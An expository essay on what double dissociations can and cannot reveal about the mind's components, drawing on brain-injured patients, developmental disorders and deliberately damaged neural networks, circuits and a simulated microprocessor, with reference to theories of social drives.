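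Researchers first attributed Broca's aphasia, a language disorder, to one faulty system for grammar. They then found that some patients had trouble with grammar only when speaking, and others only when listening. Even among patients who had trouble constructing sentences, some struggled with function words, such as "the", but not with word endings, and others struggled only with the endings. People who score above the cut-off for psychopathy could be just as mixed a group.

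### Assumptions about what damage does

Even if researchers have found a crossed pair with reliable gaps and have not hand-picked it, they still have to assume something about what healthy people have in common and what damage does in order to learn about normal minds from these patients. Davies sets out the usual assumptions, which go back to Caramazza.

One assumption is universality, which holds that all healthy people have the same mental components, connected in the same way. In the stereo comparison, both stereos have to be the same model. If H.M. and K.F. had always had different kinds of memory system, we could not combine their cases as evidence about one system. Universality allows a component to work better in some people than in others, so a social drive could vary widely in strength among healthy people. But it treats the complete lack of a component as an abnormality.

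Another assumption is that damage only removes or weakens parts of the system. Caramazza calls this transparency. Max Coltheart, a psychologist who helped found the field's main journal, calls it subtractivity and says that damage "can subtract from the system, but cannot add to it". Without this assumption, a patient's scores might reflect new mental processes that no healthy person has.

Subtractivity still allows compensation, in which the patient uses intact parts in a new way. For example, someone who can no longer recognise faces might learn to recognise friends by their voices. The damage would then not show up on a test that lets people hear the voices.

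For developmental disorders, researchers also need Residual Normality, the assumption that everything outside the impaired part has developed normally.

Even if the assumptions hold, patients' scores leave many questions about mental components unanswered. In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, the philosopher Glymour (1994) represents the mind as a diagram of components joined by pathways. He assumes that all healthy people share one diagram, that damage only deletes parts of it, and that every possible pattern of damage eventually occurs in some patient. He then asks which questions about the diagram any method could answer from patients' successes and failures.

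Two simple diagrams illustrate the difficulty. In one, tasks A and B use entirely separate components. In the other, they share a central component but reach it by separate pathways. Under Glymour's assumptions, some patients will fail only A, some only B, and some both, whichever diagram is correct. The correct diagram is therefore not identifiable from this kind of data, however many patients are tested.

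The number of patients who fail both tasks is weak evidence that the tasks share a component. Davies notes that two separate components may lie close together in the brain, so most injuries to one also damage the other. Patients would then usually fail both tasks even if the tasks had nothing in common.

### Two tasks that share almost all their machinery

The shared part could be nearly the whole system. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines two tasks that use the same machinery, except that each also needs one tiny component of its own. Damage to either component would ruin the task that needs it and leave the other intact. The double dissociation could be arbitrarily extreme, but it would be wrong to say that different systems perform the two tasks.

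Chater gives the example of digestion. The same system digests prawns and peanuts, with small chemical differences. Yet one person can be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns. Someone who knew nothing about anatomy might infer from these two cases that people have a separate digestive system for each food.

Two tasks can dissociate even if they don't rely on separate components. Chater describes two athletes with blisters, one from throwing the javelin and the other from putting the shot. The javelin thrower can still put the shot, and the shot putter can still throw the javelin, because the two events press on different parts of the hand. Both events use the whole hand, but each depends more on some parts than on others.

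In another of his examples, two tasks differ only in how people can do them after an injury. Healthy people stand up and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone who injures that hand can't write properly but can pick fruit with the other hand. Someone who injures their legs can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. Writing and fruit-picking doubly dissociate, even though healthy people use the same limbs for both.

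Back-up strategies like these could easily affect social tests. An adult who is bad at reading faces might pass a test that includes conversation by working out how people feel from what they say, but do badly on a test with silent photographs. This difference would show that conversation offers another way to reach the answer, but not that people normally use separate systems to understand faces and conversations.

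Chater objects to inferring separate systems from double dissociations as a general rule, but he does not dismiss evidence from patients. He points out that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of theory can't reproduce it. For instance, some people with brain damage can still read familiar words but struggle with invented ones, a pattern that is hard to explain with certain models of reading.

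### Reversed association

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, raise two objections to inferring separate mental processes from dissociations. First, a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. Second, the inference usually assumes selective influence, meaning that an injury or an experimental change affects one process and leaves the others alone. They say most psychologists would now reject this assumption.

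They propose looking for a different pattern, which they call a reversed association. This requires at least three patients, groups or conditions. Between some of them, scores on both tasks rise together, and between others, one score rises while the other falls. For example:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 30 | 20 |
| Patient 2 | 60 | 70 |
| Patient 3 | 90 | 40 |

Both scores rise from Patient 1 to Patient 2. The score on A rises again from Patient 2 to Patient 3, but the score on B falls.

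A single process can't produce this pattern if each task's score depends on it monotonically, meaning that strengthening the process either never lowers the score or never raises it. With only one such process, ranking the patients on B would give the same order as on A, or the reverse. In the table, the order from worst to best is 1, 2, 3 on task A and 1, 3, 2 on task B, so at least two processes must be involved.

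Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, explains that an ordinary cross-over is weaker evidence because a single process may raise one score while lowering the other. In the example of trust, if trust alone were responsible, the better people were at making friends, the worse they would be at spotting swindlers. A reversed association also rules out this kind of single-process explanation.

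The requirement that scores depend monotonically on the process is still a serious restriction, because people do some tasks best when a process is at a middling level. For example, a slightly nervous speaker may do better than one who is too calm or terrified. If task B works like this, the three patients in the table could have low, medium and high levels of one process. Many social behaviours may also work this way, since too much friendliness can put people off, as can too little.

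Even a true reversed association shows less than Dunn and Kirsner first thought. They had held that the processes must be functionally independent, so that the strength of one does not fix the strength of the other. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, give a counterexample. In a slightly modified version of it, two processes have strengths p₁ and p₂, and the second always weakens as the first grows:

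p₂ = 1 − p₁²

Task A depends on both processes, and its score is p₁ + p₂. Task B depends only on the second process, and its score is p₂. If p₁ is 0.2, the scores are 1.16 on A and 0.96 on B. If p₁ is 0.5, they are 1.25 and 0.75. If p₁ is 0.9, they are 1.09 and 0.19. As p₁ increases, the score on A rises and then falls, while the score on B falls throughout. This is a reversed association, even though p₁ completely determines p₂.

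An engineer could correctly infer from these scores that there are two processes, but not that they can vary independently. In this system, anyone with more of the first process has less of the second. If compassion and suspicion were related in this way, researchers could learn from patients that both exist, but not that either can change alone. Kadlec and van Rooij find that a reversed association does establish independence if each task uses only one process, but researchers rarely know that in advance.

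### Inference to the best explanation

Davies and Coltheart defend the method as inference to the best explanation, in which scientists compare the available explanations and favour the one that best accounts for all the evidence. Davies points out that no evidence in any science logically guarantees the theory that explains it. Psychologists infer mental processes from reaction times in the same fallible way, and he notes that they don't dismiss reaction times as evidence for that reason.

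The patient G.R. shows how such an inference can succeed. After a missile injured his brain, he read "daughter" aloud as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". The dominant theory at the time was that readers have to turn print into sound before they can understand it. But G.R. got none of the sounds of "guilty" right and still produced a word with a related meaning, so the best explanation was that people also have a direct route from print to meaning.

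G.R. provided strong evidence without a second patient, because the existing theory could not easily explain his errors. Bayes' rule expresses how much a pattern should change someone's confidence:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the pattern if the processes are separate ÷ probability of the pattern if they are not)

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the processes are separate. If a double dissociation has a 50% chance of appearing with separate processes and a 1% chance without them, observing one should raise their confidence to about 98%. If the chances are 50% and 40%, it should raise their confidence only to about 56%. Chater's examples raise the probability of a double dissociation without separate processes, which reduces its value as evidence but doesn't eliminate it. On this point he and Davies largely agree, since both want researchers to judge each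 case on its merits.

The same calculation explains why the results on psychopathic and autistic traits did not settle the argument between Byrnes and Cannell. Both theories fit those results, so the ratio between them is close to 1.

The explanations also have to be specific enough to compare. Davies discusses a 1988 complaint by the psychologist Mark Seidenberg that neuropsychologists often drew diagrams of boxes and arrows without specifying how the boxes worked. Nobody could then tell whether the proposed mechanism would produce the patients' scores. Similarly, researchers can attribute almost any failure of kindness to damage in a box labelled "empathy" until someone specifies what the box takes in, what it computes and what it affects.

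If the assumptions about damage hold, a reliable crossed pair supports the modest conclusion that the two tasks differ in what they require. The difference may be an entire system, a tiny component, a heavier reliance on one part of a shared system, or a back-up strategy that works for only one task. The scores alone are not enough to determine its function or size.

The children with callous traits described by Viding and McCrory provide weaker evidence, because they show only a single dissociation and the two measures may differ in sensitivity. If the difference is real, it could still come from either a weak drive or the children's habit of looking less at people's eyes. Researchers could test this by directing the children to look at the eyes. If their responses became normal, that would suggest a problem of attention, although the children might look less in the first place because other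 people's feelings don't interest them.

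## Double dissociations in systems without separate modules

Researchers can look inside an artificial system, unlike a patient's mind, to check whether the parts they have inferred are there. Several groups have damaged artificial systems they fully understood (neural networks, a memory circuit and a computer chip) and compared the parts a neuropsychologist would infer with the real ones.

### A small network with a rule and an exception

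An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, or weights. Each unit adds up the signals it receives and sends out its own signal. During training, a program gradually adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs.

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with 8 input units, one hidden layer of 16 units and 8 output units. Each input was a string of eight ones and zeros. The network had to reproduce the string unchanged unless it began with 1111 or 0000, in which case the network had to flip the last three digits. For example, 10110101 stayed the same, but 11110101 became 11110010. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the main rule and 32 followed the exception, or sub-rule. The network saw each sub-rule string twice as often as each rule string.

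Nothing in the design reserved any units for the rule or the sub-rule. Bullinaria and Chater then damaged the trained network in various ways and reported the strongest dissociations they found, including these:

| Damage | Errors on rule strings | Errors on sub-rule strings |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hidden unit 1 | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing hidden unit 2 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Removing one input connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
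| Removing a different input connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Scaling all weights by the same factor | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 21.4% | 84.4% |

Without unit 1, the network failed on half of the sub-rule strings but almost none of the others. Without unit 2, it did worse on the rule strings. Together, these results form a double dissociation, and removing one or the other of two input connections produces an even clearer one. Someone who saw only these scores might infer that the network has one part for the rule and another for the exception.

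Bullinaria and Chater think this would be a mistake. In their view, a few units happen to have a large effect on the output without doing any identifiable job. The networks' errors support this view. Damage to an "exception part" should cause errors in only the last three digits, but the damaged networks sometimes got other digits of the sub-rule strings wrong.

The evidence for some of these dissociations is also weaker than it looks. The table contains the most striking results from a network with 16 hidden units and 128 input connections to try. Bullinaria and Chater also tested 10,000 networks with random weights, which had learned neither task. About 8% showed a gap that should occur only 1% of the time according to their statistical test. The test probably went wrong because it treated errors as independent, although one bad weight can cause errors on many strings. The result for hidden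 unit 2 only just passed the 1% level, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Larger networks

Shallice had objected to earlier demonstrations of this kind because single units matter too much in a tiny network, whereas no single neuron is likely to matter much in a brain. Bullinaria and Chater accept that their network has this problem, since it has only about twice as many hidden units as the task requires.

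Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains how a network's size affects whether damage appears to produce double dissociations. Suppose an output unit receives signals of 9, −7 and 2, which add up to 4. If damage removes the 9, the total falls to −5 and the unit's answer reverses. Bullinaria found many single signals larger than the total in a network with 30 hidden units, but very few in one with 100. As networks grew and no single unit mattered much, the apparent double dissociations turned into single ones.

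In most of the remaining losses, irregular items failed before regular ones. When a network learns several items that follow the same rule, the changes to its weights add up, whereas the changes for irregular items partly cancel out. Regular items can therefore withstand more damage.

Suppose an output is correct if its total is at least 2.2, and the total is 8 for a rule item and 4 for an exception. Damage that halves every signal reduces these to 4 and 2, so only the exception fails. Damage of this kind can never make the rule item fail and leave the exception correct, and in general the items the network learned first are the last to fail.

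Frequent practice also increases the margin. In 1993, Marchman reported that a network that had learned English past tenses lost regular verbs before irregular ones when damaged. Bullinaria attributes this to her training material, in which irregular verbs appeared up to 15 times as often as regular ones.

He later used this effect to produce a true cross-over in a network with 100 hidden units. When irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as regular ones, light damage mainly affected the regular items and heavy damage mainly affected the irregular ones. Removing hidden units and removing connections also reduced performance on the two kinds of item at different rates. He obtained two networks with opposite patterns by choosing the right amount of each kind of damage.

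This result required careful balancing, but Bullinaria points out that natural languages have a similar balance. Rare irregular words tend to disappear or become regular, so most surviving irregular words are common. Two patients could therefore show a double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular words without having separate systems for them.

### Retraining after damage

People often improve quickly after a brain injury, so Bullinaria and Chater also retrained their damaged networks. In networks with barely enough units for the task, retraining could create, remove or even reverse a dissociation. Networks with plenty of spare units recovered completely, leaving no dissociation.

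Bullinaria later argued that retraining a damaged network on the original material will usually widen an existing gap in performance, because the network relearns fastest what it learned fastest the first time. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph found this in a model of reading. They compared it with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that mainly affects irregular words. Immediately after the damage, the model showed only a small difference in performance between regular and irregular words, but retraining turned this into a strong dissociation.

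A patient's scores may depend as much on recovery as on the injury. Two people with the same injury could show different dissociations because one practised more, or practised different tasks, during recovery. Damage before any training raises separate problems, which are closer to those of developmental disorders.

The way researchers simulate an injury may also affect the result. Bullinaria and Chater obtained similar patterns in larger networks whether they removed units, removed connections, weakened all the weights or added noise. But Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) point out in *On simulating neural damage in connectionist networks* that researchers have often just assumed these methods are equivalent, although some theories of particular disorders depend on differences between them.

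### Concrete and abstract words

The best-known claim of a double dissociation without modules concerns people with deep dyslexia, who make errors of meaning such as reading "forest" as "tree". One patient, P.W., read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, while another, C.A.V., read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones. These scores suggest that people have separate stores for the two kinds of word.

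In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) reproduced this pattern in a network that he and Shallice had built to read 40 words aloud. Its 32 letter units sent signals through 10 hidden units to 98 meaning units, each of which stood for a feature, such as being soft or living in the countryside. The meaning units exchanged signals with 10 "clean-up" units, which pulled a roughly correct pattern towards the exact meaning of a word. Further layers turned the meaning into sounds.

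Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words more features than abstract words because they assumed that people know more about what a post is like than about what the past is like. Both kinds of word used the same units and connections.

When Plaut removed connections from the letter units to the hidden units, the network mainly lost abstract words. When he removed connections to the clean-up units, it mainly lost concrete words. But Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) explain in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* that random damage to either set of connections could occasionally produce the opposite pattern.

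Every word needs the connections from the letters and can use the clean-up units, so neither of the two places is a module for abstract or concrete words. Abstract and concrete words differ in how much they depend on each place. A concrete word has many features, so the clean-up units can use the active ones to fill in the rest. An abstract word has few features and gets less help from the clean-up units, so it depends more on an accurate signal from the letters.

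Bullinaria agrees with this account of the network and thinks the remaining dispute is about terminology. Plaut damaged two places with different functions, which some people would call modules. Bullinaria suggests avoiding the word and describing what each part does. The distinction matters to an engineer because deleting the clean-up units to remove concrete words would also impair the reading of abstract words, and the network could still read some concrete ones.

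Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network that connected letters directly to meanings, with no hidden or clean-up units. Instead, the meaning units were connected to each other. They trained ten versions of the network on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each version, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections in one place at a time. This gave them 100 simulated patients for each kind and level of damage.

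Damage to the connections between letters and meanings usually affected abstract words more, but at every level of damage some simulated patients did worse on concrete words. Malharin and colleagues count this as a double dissociation from damage to a single place. However, they did not test whether the gaps were larger than chance would produce, which Crawford and Garthwaite would do for a patient.

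Damage among the meaning units nearly always affected concrete words more. The scoring may explain part of this. Malharin and colleagues measured the distance between the network's output and the correct pattern of features, which tends to be greater for words with more features. If damage switched off a quarter of a word's features, the distance would be 2 for a word with 16 features but only 1 for a word with 4. But the scoring can't be the whole explanation, since damage to the letter connections usually had the opposite effect.

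### A drawing network with one setting

Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, built a network specifically to meet Shallice's objection about small networks. It draws either spirals or loops by repeatedly applying this equation:

x₍ₙ₊₁₎ = λ × xₙ × (1 − x₍ₙ₋₁₎)

Each new value depends on the previous two. If you plot each value against the one before it, the points form a spiral when λ is below 2 and a loop when λ is above 2. The network might use a λ of 1.95 for spirals and 2.05 for loops.

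Ganis and Chater spread this calculation over large groups of units, so each unit has only a small influence and contributes equally to both tasks. Damage to a group of connections effectively multiplies λ by some factor. If the damage mostly removes connections that excite other units, λ might fall by 5%. This lowers the setting for loops from 2.05 to about 1.95, and the network draws spirals whichever shape it is supposed to draw. If the damage mostly removes connections that inhibit other units, λ might rise by 5%, and the network draws only loops.

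This is a clean double dissociation in a system with no part dedicated to either task. Bullinaria's large networks mostly lost exceptions first because damage reduced the signals that kept their answers correct. In the drawing network, damage can raise or lower a setting, and each change impairs a different task. Ganis and Chater acknowledge that a single example doesn't show how often this happens in brains. They also chose an equation whose behaviour changes abruptly at a particular value.

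Byrnes's formula for social reward, r = f × a × p, could also produce a double dissociation. Someone who registered everybody as a friend (a positive f) would feel sympathy but no spite, and someone who registered everybody as an enemy (a negative f) would feel spite but no sympathy. In this formula the two people differ only in the value of f, so an engineer could not conclude from them that sympathy and spite come from separate circuits.

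### A circuit with real parts

A double dissociation can also mislead when a system does have separate parts. *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, a companion paper by Chater and Ganis, describes a device that performs two tasks on a stream of the letters "a" and "b". In the repetition task, it outputs each letter as it arrives. In the rehearsal task, it keeps outputting one letter and ignores all later letters.

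Chater and Ganis damaged the device in 30 ways. Five disrupted only repetition, nine disrupted only rehearsal, and sixteen disrupted both. A neuropsychologist might explain this with three components: one for repetition, one for rehearsal, and a switch that chooses between them.

The device is a type of flip-flop, a circuit that stores a single bit in a computer's memory. One of its two main parts lets new input through or blocks it, and the other holds the latest value in a loop and outputs it. Both tasks need both parts. To rehearse a letter, the device first has to let it in, and to repeat one, it has to output the value it has just received.

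Damage that completely disabled either part should therefore impair both tasks. The double dissociation came from smaller faults, such as a cut wire or a gate stuck on one value, that each happened to affect only one task. It suggested separate parts for repetition and rehearsal, which do not exist, and did not reveal the actual division between letting letters in and holding them.

One clue that the three-box diagram was wrong was a fault that made the device output the opposite of each letter, so that "aabab" became "bbaba". The intact device never does this, and the diagram doesn't explain it. The fault also shows a limit to the assumption of subtractivity, because damage can produce behaviour that looks like a new ability.

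The circuit has only seven gates, so a single fault affects it much more than losing a single neuron would affect a brain. Chater and Ganis meant it as an illustration, not as a model of the brain.

### Three games on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used a much larger system, an accurate simulation of the MOS 6502 processor from the Apple I computer. They ran three video games on it (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time by forcing each into a permanent "on" state. They counted a game as lost if the processor could no longer draw the game's first frame.

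Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games when disabled, and 186 stopped only one. Disabling any of the others made no difference.

If one transistor is necessary only for Donkey Kong and another only for Space Invaders, the two faults form a perfect double dissociation. This is better evidence than most neuropsychologists ever have, because the simulation gives the same result every time, which rules out chance, every test used the same chip design, and Jonas and Kording knew exactly what they had damaged.

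Yet the chip has no part dedicated to Donkey Kong. Its transistors form general-purpose components, such as circuits that add numbers, and each game uses these components differently. Disabling a transistor might stop only one game because the other two happen not to need an operation it supports during startup. Jonas and Kording think such a transistor is unlikely to matter in the same way for other games.

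The modest conclusion from a double dissociation still holds here, since the games require different things from the chip. But it would be a mistake to name a part after the task that fails without it. An engineer who copied the 186 transistors into another machine would not enable it to play any of the games.

The experiment also does little to identify the chip's real parts. The registers, which hold numbers while the chip works on them, and the arithmetic unit are separate areas with different jobs. But every game needs both, so serious damage to either would usually stop all three games, making the results look alike.

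Jonas and Kording suggest that researchers would learn more from disabling transistors if the processor had a simpler task. If it only repeated one mathematical operation, for example, the results would be more informative about the components involved. They also caution against generalising too readily from chips to brains, which are less orderly and can partly reorganise after an injury. Even so, they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

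### When parts are false and when they are missed

Someone who infers a system's parts from double dissociations can infer a part that does not exist or miss one that does.

In a small system, dissociations are likely to suggest parts that don't exist, because losing a single element can have large and arbitrary effects. For human brains, this is less of a concern than the possibility that two tasks may use the same parts to different degrees, as in Plaut's network, or depend on opposite values of one setting, as in the drawing network. The second possibility seems especially relevant to social dispositions, because people can be too trusting as well as too wary. Psychopathy and Williams syndrome also don't result from an injury to one small area, so a changed setting explains them at least as naturally as a missing part.

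Real parts are easy to miss if both tasks need them or if something else can take over their work. Suppose an injury has a 10% chance of destroying any given part. If a function has one independent back-up, the injury has a 1% chance of destroying both copies, so most patients will keep the function.

Widespread damage can hide real parts too. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network with 100 units for long multiplication, 100 for long division and 200 for everything else. Removing 10 units at random would have about a 5% chance of missing the division units entirely, and removing 40 would have about a 1 in 200,000 chance. Nearly every network with that much damage would be damaged in both parts, so researchers might never find a case in which only one had failed. Brain injuries are more informative if neurons with the same function lie close together, because a local injury can then destroy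 one part and spare another.

Byrnes's formula also includes arousal, a, which researchers could easily miss. It multiplies everything else, so a person without it would get no social reward of any kind. Comparing that person's sympathy, spite and wish for approval would reveal only a general loss, but a designer who wanted to reproduce any of them would have to build something that serves the same function as arousal.

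## Damage before learning and damage after learning

The same fault can have very different effects before and after learning. Plaut, Bullinaria and the others who damaged artificial networks mostly did so after training, which resembles a stroke in an adult. The causes of psychopathy and Williams syndrome, however, are at work while the child is still learning about other people.

### Residual Normality

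Many researchers interpret developmental disorders with methods that neuropsychologists designed for brain-injured adults. If a child reads familiar words well but struggles with invented ones, they conclude that the child never properly acquired a route from letters to sounds, and that the rest of the reading system is normal. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, point out that this second conclusion is an assumption, called Residual Normality. The assumption requires the other parts of the system to develop independently of the impaired one.

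In *What can developmental disorders tell us about the neurocomputational constraints*, Karmiloff-Smith and Thomas object to calling the abilities of a child with a developmental disorder "intact" or "preserved". These words suggest that something survived an injury, but such a child never had a normal system to lose. Researchers usually know only that the child scored in the normal range on a standard test, and they infer that the process behind the score developed normally too.

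Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith reject Residual Normality as a default, though they don't claim it is always false, so anyone who relies on it has to argue for it in each case. One of their reasons is that parts of the mind affect each other as they develop. For example, a child who has trouble turning letters into sounds may depend more on recognising whole words, and that ability would then develop unusually as well. They also think genetic abnormalities tend to affect much of the brain.

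People who assume Residual Normality also have little reason to check it, because a normal score seems to confirm it. For example, researchers first described face recognition as spared in Williams syndrome, and only later found that people with the syndrome recognise faces in an unusual way.

### The same damage before and after training

To see how much the timing of damage matters, Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith trained a network to form the past tenses of 500 invented verbs modelled on English ones. Of these, 410 were regular, like "talk" and "talked", and 90 were exceptions, like "hide" and "hid". The network had 90 input units, 50 hidden units and 100 output units. They made it this large partly because Bullinaria and Chater had warned that damage to very small networks can produce misleading patterns.

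Without damage, the network learned every regular verb and every exception. It also gave the correct regular ending to 77% of new verbs. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith then damaged the network in several ways, either before training or after it:

| Damage | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Removing connections | Removing 80% of them reduced the score on regular verbs to about 90% | Removing 2.5% of them had the same effect |
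| Adding random noise to the hidden units | At a noise level of 0.2, the network learned nothing | At a noise level of 0.7, it still got some verbs right |
| Making units respond more sharply to small changes in input | Little effect | The score on exceptions fell from 100% to 30%, with only a small dip for regular verbs |

Losing even a few connections destroys knowledge in a trained network, because the connections store what it has learned. An untrained network loses only some of its capacity and can learn with the connections that remain. Noise does more harm before training, because the network never gets a reliable signal to learn from, whereas a trained network can tolerate some interference. A network that starts with sharper units adjusts its connections to suit them as it learns, but if the units are sharpened after training, the connections still suit the old ones.

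Early and late damage produced different patterns of errors even when the overall harm was similar, which suggests that these differences don't arise only because one kind of damage needs a larger dose to do the same harm. With a little noise during training, the network scored 90% on regular verbs and 69% on exceptions, a gap of 21 points. With more noise after training, it scored 87% and 79%, a gap of 8 points. Regular verbs follow the same rule, so learning some helps the network learn the others. This can offset noise that prevents the network from learning the exceptions.

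The sharper units are the most awkward case for anyone who infers parts from dissociations. Someone who tested the network damaged after training might conclude that it had lost a part for exceptions, but they would find almost nothing wrong with the network damaged before training, even though both networks have the same change in the same units.

### When one route takes over another's work

Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith tested Residual Normality in a network with two routes from input to output. The direct route had no hidden units and was better suited to regular verbs. The indirect route had 20 hidden units and was better suited to exceptions. After normal training, each route contributed more to the type of verb it was suited to, although both routes contributed to both types.

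When one route was damaged before training, the other took over some of the damaged route's work but became worse at its own, so the network made more errors on all kinds of verb. Residual Normality did not hold, because the intact route did not develop as it would have in an undamaged network.

This happens because the two routes learn from a shared error. Suppose that in a much simpler system, each route contributes a number that starts at 0, and the two numbers should add up to 1. On each trial, each route increases its number by a tenth of the gap between the sum and 1, so they end up contributing 0.5 each. If you delete one route after training, the output drops to 0.5, but if you delete it before training, the other route learns to contribute the full 1.

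The system that lost a route before training would pass a test of its output. But its remaining route is twice as strong as normal, and there is no second route if something else goes wrong. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith found a similar weakness in their network: early damage left it more vulnerable to later damage, even when it had learned its task reasonably well.

### Present function and its history

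The psychologists Jackson and Coltheart defended the use of adult methods for developmental disorders in 2001. As Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith explain, Jackson and Coltheart distinguish the proximal cause of a problem, which is what is wrong with the system now, from distal causes such as a brain injury, an unusual gene or poor schooling. They think psychologists can find the proximal cause without knowing the distal one, just as a repairer can tell that a stereo's tuner doesn't work without knowing whether somebody dropped the stereo or the factory forgot a wire.

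Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith accept that the two questions are different, and that a psychologist can check whether the other parts are normal without considering history. But they argue that history affects what someone can infer from the scores. To show this, they built a second version of their two-route network and trained the direct route only on regular verbs and the indirect route only on exceptions. Neither route could take over the other's work, so Residual Normality held.

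They then damaged the indirect route in both versions, either before or after training. All four damaged networks did well on regular verbs and badly on exceptions. In the version with Residual Normality, the good scores came from a normal direct route. In the original version with early damage, they came from two routes that had both developed unusually. A psychologist therefore could not tell from the scores alone whether the direct route was normal.

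When the damage came after training, the dissociation reflected at least partly separate routes in both versions. The traditional inference is therefore safer for injured adults, even if their mental parts formed through learning.

McGeer (2007), in *Why neuroscience matters to cognitive neuropsychology*, argues more generally that psychologists can't use patients' scores alone to test assumptions about the rest of the system, because they need those assumptions to interpret the scores. She concludes that they also need evidence from the brain. In the two-route networks, that would mean examining the direct route itself.

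Jackson and Coltheart's approach may still be enough for a teacher who wants to know what a child needs help with today, but it is less useful to an engineer deciding which part to build. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop discusses the hypothesis that some children with language impairments had trouble telling sounds apart at a crucial age and later grew out of it. An accurate description of these children's present abilities would list poor language and normal hearing. An engineer who relied on it might look for a missing language part when the original fault was in hearing.

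### When the rest of a system can develop normally

Residual Normality would hold if the mind had innate modules that developed independently. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith think the evidence for such modules is weak, so they also consider how it could hold in a system whose parts specialise through learning. They suggest five conditions that could help, some of which overlap:

- The parts are suited to such different work that neither can do the other's. In one model of how infants reach for moving objects, one channel registers what an object looks like and another registers where it is. If one channel fails, the other has almost none of the information it would need to replace it.
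- The parts compete so strongly that the winner does all the work of one kind and is shut out of the rest. The same part also has to win in both normal and unusual development.
- The parts specialise early and irreversibly, before the disorder affects them.
- Something directs each kind of problem to a fixed part, as in the second version of the network. A theory would then have to explain where this guidance comes from.
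- Each part has too little capacity to take on extra work. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith think this may be necessary but would not be sufficient.

They expect Residual Normality to fail for closely related abilities but think it may hold across broader divisions, such as between the cortex and the regions beneath it. This matters for Byrnes's theory, which places innate drives mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem and most learning elsewhere. If he is right, a person born without one social drive might have all the others at normal strength, but whatever the missing drive would have trained, including habits and learned predictors, would develop differently. Residual Normality could then hold for the person's reward function but not for much of what they learned from it.

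The simulations are limited evidence about people because they show that Residual Normality can fail, but not how often it does. In a commentary published with Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith's article, the psychologist Richard Cooper points out that both simulations used backpropagation, a method that adjusts all the connections to reduce errors in the output. Researchers already knew that such networks can compensate for early damage, and most doubt that brains learn this way. If brains compensate less than these networks do, Residual Normality may hold more often in people than in the simulations.

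In their commentary, Naama Friedmann and Aviah Gvion offer evidence that developmental disorders can be very selective. They describe 12 Hebrew-speaking children and adolescents who mixed up the order of letters, an error like reading "beard" as "bread". These readers made letter-order errors on 15% of words but replaced letters on only 1%. For people who acquired the problem through brain damage, the figures were 21% and 1%.

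The young readers also made another kind of error, on 5.7% of words, because they hadn't learned how particular words are spelled and pronounced. The injured adults had learned this before their injuries and did not make such errors. Friedmann and Gvion attribute the extra errors to a lack of reading experience and deny that they count against Residual Normality. But on Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith's definition, the errors seem to count against it, because the children's knowledge of words did not develop independently of their trouble with letter order.

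### Removing a reward term early or late

Timing also matters when the missing part is a reward term. Suppose an agent receives a reward r each time it comforts someone, and V is the value it has learned to place on doing so. On each trial, V moves towards r by 0.1 of the gap:

V ← V + 0.1 × (r − V)

If V starts at 0 and r is 1, then after n trials V is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. After 50 trials, it is about 0.99. If the designer then deletes the reward term, r becomes 0. V doesn't change at that moment, but it falls by a tenth on each later trial and reaches about 0.35 after ten. In an agent that never had the term, V stays at 0.

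| Agent | V when tested |
|---|---|
| Had the term for 50 trials, tested just after its removal | 0.99 |
| Had the term for 50 trials, tested ten trials after its removal | 0.35 |
| Never had the term | 0 |

At the time of testing, all three agents have the same reward function, which is missing one term. Yet one agent values comforting people as much as an ordinary agent does, one values it about a third as much, and one does not value it at all.

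The decline depends on experience, not time. An agent that rarely has the chance to comfort anyone could keep a value close to 0.99 for years after losing the reward. Someone studying this agent might wrongly conclude that the reward had nothing to do with its kindness.

Studying the agent that never had the term could lead to the opposite mistake. Byrnes suggested that most people practise thinking about others because it feels good, and that people with psychopathy may never form the habit. If so, a child born without that reward would care less about others and have less practice at understanding them. An observer might think that two parts were missing when only the reward was. Thomas, in *Language acquisition in developmental disorders*, describes the same ambiguity in language disorders. When two abilities both develop unusually, they may depend on one system, or on two systems that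 affect each other during development.

An adult who lost the reward through injury would at first keep the skill and the habit, so injuries in adulthood can hide the reward's role in learning them. Developmental disorders can make it hard to separate the reward from its consequences. Comparing the two kinds of case would be more informative than studying either alone, provided that they involve the same reward.

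### Macaques with early and late amygdala damage

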